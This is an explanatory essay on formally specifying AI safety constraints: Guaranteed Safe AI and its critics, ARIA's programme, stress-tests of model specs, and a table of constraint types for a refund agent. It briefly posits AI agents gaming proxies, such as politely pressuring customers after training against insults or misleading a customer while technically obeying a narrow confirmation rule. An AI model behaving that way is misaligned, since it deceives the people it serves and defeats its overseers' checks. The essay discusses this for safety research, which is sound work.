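| 2 | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | the text and the system that interprets it |
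| 3 | hand-written formal rules for limited properties | the rules and their short definitions |
| 4 | logic in which neural networks represent some human concepts | the formula and the networks |
| 5 | many parts, which AI systems write and people audit | every part |
| 6 | hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | a very long formal text |
| 7 | everything people might want, in all contexts | a complete account of human values |

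A specification that combines `G ¬harm` with a learned classifier is at level 4. It ranks above hand-written rules for limited properties because it could prevent more kinds of damage, but an auditor can check those rules much more easily.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is difficult to define. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so the definition would need a very detailed world model. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes. People also disagree in borderline cases about whether anyone has been harmed.

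A developer can use a proxy for harm, something easier to measure that usually accompanies it. For example, a rule could forbid messages containing threats or insults. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. An agent trained to avoid insults may learn to pressure customers politely. An auditor should therefore ask whether the developer also used the proxy in training.

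Another option is a rule that is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. If an agent may send only messages from an approved list, the specification `G (send → approved)` is short and exact, but the agent can't answer any question for which the list has no suitable reply.

### Objections and replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal methods won't provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. A proof applies to symbols and rules, and the physical world matches them only approximately. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its landing software was free of certain internal errors, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed.

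Dickson's objection to specifications is clearest in the case of misinformation. A chatbot's developer can't know whether someone will quote an answer in a speech, post it online or send it to a friend. Even a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead when it appears out of context. A rule against misinformation would therefore need a definition that covers how people use and understand an answer, as well as whether it is true.

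In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the related objection that the three-part approach moves the problem without solving it. Developers would have to convince him that the world model is accurate enough, and he would rather they spent the time analysing specific threats directly.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model only has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and possibly more. For example, a model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. A monitor can also watch for events outside the model and switch to a safer backup system. She adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions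 about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

This answer works well where people know the relevant limits, such as those on an aircraft's acceleration, but less well for human behaviour. In a comment on Ammann's reply, one critic asks how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids an AI system from exploiting it. A model that allowed for every possible human reaction to every message would be sound, but the verifier could never approve any message, because someone might react to it by doing something dangerous.

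Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that good world models are possible. Many of the scenarios that worry them involve AI systems that can reliably carry out complicated plans. They argue that if an AI system can predict the world well enough to do this, people can also build a sufficiently accurate model. But such a system needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try. A model could therefore be accurate enough to find a working plan but not accurate enough for the proof.

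The two sides also disagree about how strong the guarantees should be. Dickson read the proposal as promising a 0% failure rate. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that it doesn't depend on this, because a specification may limit the probability of a harmful outcome. For instance, it could require a probability below one in a million. Such a limit is easier to meet, but it still needs a definition of harm.

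Guarantees over shorter periods are also easier to obtain. If a world model is wrong with a probability of at most 0.1% per step, a proven policy has at least a (1 − 0.001)ⁿ chance of meeting its specification over n steps, according to Dalrymple and colleagues' formula. That minimum is 95% for 50 steps and 37% for 1,000. Ammann therefore suggests approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. This doesn't help with harm that appears only after the period ends, such as the effects of bad medical advice.

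### Narrow cases

Dalrymple and colleagues also list tasks with much simpler specifications, such as making computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in permitted locations, and DNA synthesisers that cannot produce certain pathogens.

The debate about DNA synthesisers shows how much the choice of proposition matters. "Never produce a harmful sequence" would require a program to predict what any sequence might do in a human body, and Dickson argues convincingly that biology is far from being able to do this. "Produce only sequences on the approved list" requires no such prediction:

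`G (synthesise → on_list)`

A biosafety board would decide which sequences to approve, and the machine would only have to compare texts. Researchers could not make a new sequence until the board had reviewed it, and the board could still approve a dangerous one by mistake. The approach also doesn't answer another of Dickson's objections, that someone has to make sure the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes to its hardware.

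Critics disagree about how much of the wider proposal will work. In the discussion of Ammann's reply, one commenter calls it "risible" to claim that anyone will specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. Another finds most of the proposal unpromising in the short term but thinks AI could help make software more secure.

Some of the largest public funding for this research has moved towards software security. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a programme called Safeguarded AI, which originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*). In late 2025, the programme shifted its efforts from its planned machine-learning work towards its mathematical tools. The first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

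ARIA (2025) explains the shift by saying that AI may change society sooner than expected and that developers get feedback on software much faster than in other fields. It also refers to an earlier American defence programme that used formal verification to make software more secure. These reasons have little to do with the difficulty of defining harm, so the shift is not an admission that broader specifications are impossible. But software does suit short specifications, since "this program never writes outside its own memory" has an exact meaning.

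### Rule documents in ordinary language

Developers of language models mostly describe the behaviour they want in long documents written in ordinary language, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. They can use these documents to ask a model to assume good intentions, respect the spirit of an instruction or remain objective, none of which has a short definition in terms of observable events. The documents can also guide a model's response to a request that nobody anticipated.

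The drawback is that the meaning of the rules depends on the reader. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) asks what a developer has told a model by asking it to be "just", since the answer varies with culture, language and period. The paper cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that rules for interpreting rules need interpretation themselves. It suggests adding many varied examples of how the principles apply. These would make the specification longer, and a model would still have to generalise from them to new cases.

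In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for contradictions and gaps in the Model Spec. They used a list of 3,307 values, such as "task adherence" and "business optimization", and had language models write requests that set two of these values against each other. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve a company's costs. The researchers collected answers from 12 models to more than 300,000 such requests and measured how strongly each answer favoured either value.

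Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. A model failed if at least two judges considered its answer non-compliant or ambiguous. In a random sample, all five models failed on 1.1% of requests. Among requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another, all five failed on 5.1%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong disagreement between models points to problems in the document, and some of their examples support this. If a request could serve either legitimate research or a dangerous purpose, answering it may violate a safety rule, while refusing it violates the rule to assume good intentions.

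Other examples are less convincing. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec says no topic is off limits. Zhang and colleagues see a conflict between that principle and the document's rules on factual accuracy. But the document also includes a similar example, about a tobacco company, in which the model is supposed to help, so the models may have failed to follow a fairly clear instruction. The requests were also designed to provoke conflicts, so these percentages don't show how often such problems occur in ordinary use.

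The judges themselves often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1%, o3 to 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5%. Any two of them agreed 72% of the time on average, but with these rates of objection they would have agreed about 52% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the improvement over chance with the largest possible improvement:

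`(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42`

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Because the judges disagree, the failure rate depends heavily on how many of them must object. For the requests where the models disagreed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time if two judges had to object, but 49.4% of the time if one objection was enough.

Zhang and colleagues checked the judges' reasoning and found that most disagreements came from different readings of the document, not from oversights. In one case, a homeschooling parent wanted a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model provided one without stating anything false. One judge accepted this and another considered the omission itself a violation of factual accuracy, but the phrase "factually accurate" doesn't determine which of them is right.

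These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might agree more often. But agreement wouldn't prove that their interpretation matched what the document's writers intended, since similar training could lead them to the same misreading.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also finds vague and conflicting principles in the constitutions that developers use for training. Without guidance on interpretation, different models interpret the same principle differently. For example, a model could read one vague principle as permission to protect humanity even at some cost to individual users. The paper borrows two remedies from law: revising a rule's text, and keeping the text but telling every judge how to interpret it. It tests the second remedy by giving judge models 12 strategies for interpreting the same rule.

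Researchers have also tried to infer the principles behind people's choices between answers. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports an experiment that did this with two language models, each producing a list of principles. The lists predicted people's preferences on new examples about equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%, but one emphasised understanding the user's feelings and relationships and the other practical advice and avoiding repetition. An auditor who read only one list could easily mistake it for the explanation of what people want.

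Formal rules avoid many of these problems only because someone has already decided what their propositions mean. A solver can prove that two formulas conflict, whereas Zhang and colleagues had to generate hundreds of thousands of requests to find likely conflicts in the Model Spec. But if both formulas contain *harm*, the solver can't determine what counts as harm in cases where people disagree.

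### Where the boundary lies

Constraints tend to have short formal statements when they concern events that software already records. They become long or unclear when they concern reasons, beliefs or distant effects:

| Type | Example | What the definitions require |
|---|---|---|
| Event | never call the deletion tool | the tool's name |
| Order | no refund before approval | the names of two tools |
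| Count | at most two transfers | a counter |
| Permission | only managers approve refunds | a reliable record of who is a manager |
| Intent | never delay a refund to discourage the customer | the reason for the delay |
| Deception | never mislead the customer | what the customer will conclude, and whether it is true |
| Harm | never leave the customer worse off | later effects, and what would have happened otherwise |

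Researchers dispute how firm this boundary is. Dalrymple and colleagues cite formal definitions of harm and causation by Sander Beckers and others, and think it is feasible, though difficult, to write some of these concepts down by hand. But a short general definition may still need a long world model. A definition of harm also has to specify which comparison counts, because if an agent refuses a refund that the customer wasn't entitled to, the customer is worse off than with the refund but no worse off than before asking.

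Some constraints are short but can't be expressed as a rule about a single trace. "The decision would have been the same for a customer of another nationality" is a claim about two sessions that differ in one fact. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a hyperproperty. Dalrymple and colleagues include hyperproperties among possible safety specifications, but a monitor with access only to the actual session can't check this one. An auditor would have to run the agent again with the nationality changed.

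A developer can also move the boundary by changing what the agent is able to do. Suppose an agent must not tell customers that it has issued a refund when it hasn't. If the agent writes freely, a classifier has to recognise every way of making this claim. If it can confirm refunds only through a tool that sends a fixed message, the rule becomes

`G (send_confirmation → O refund_succeeded)`

Both propositions now come from the log, and the rule needs no definition of deception. But it covers only this one false claim, and only if the agent has no other way to make it. An agent that can still write "your money is on its way" in the chat can mislead the customer without breaking the rule.
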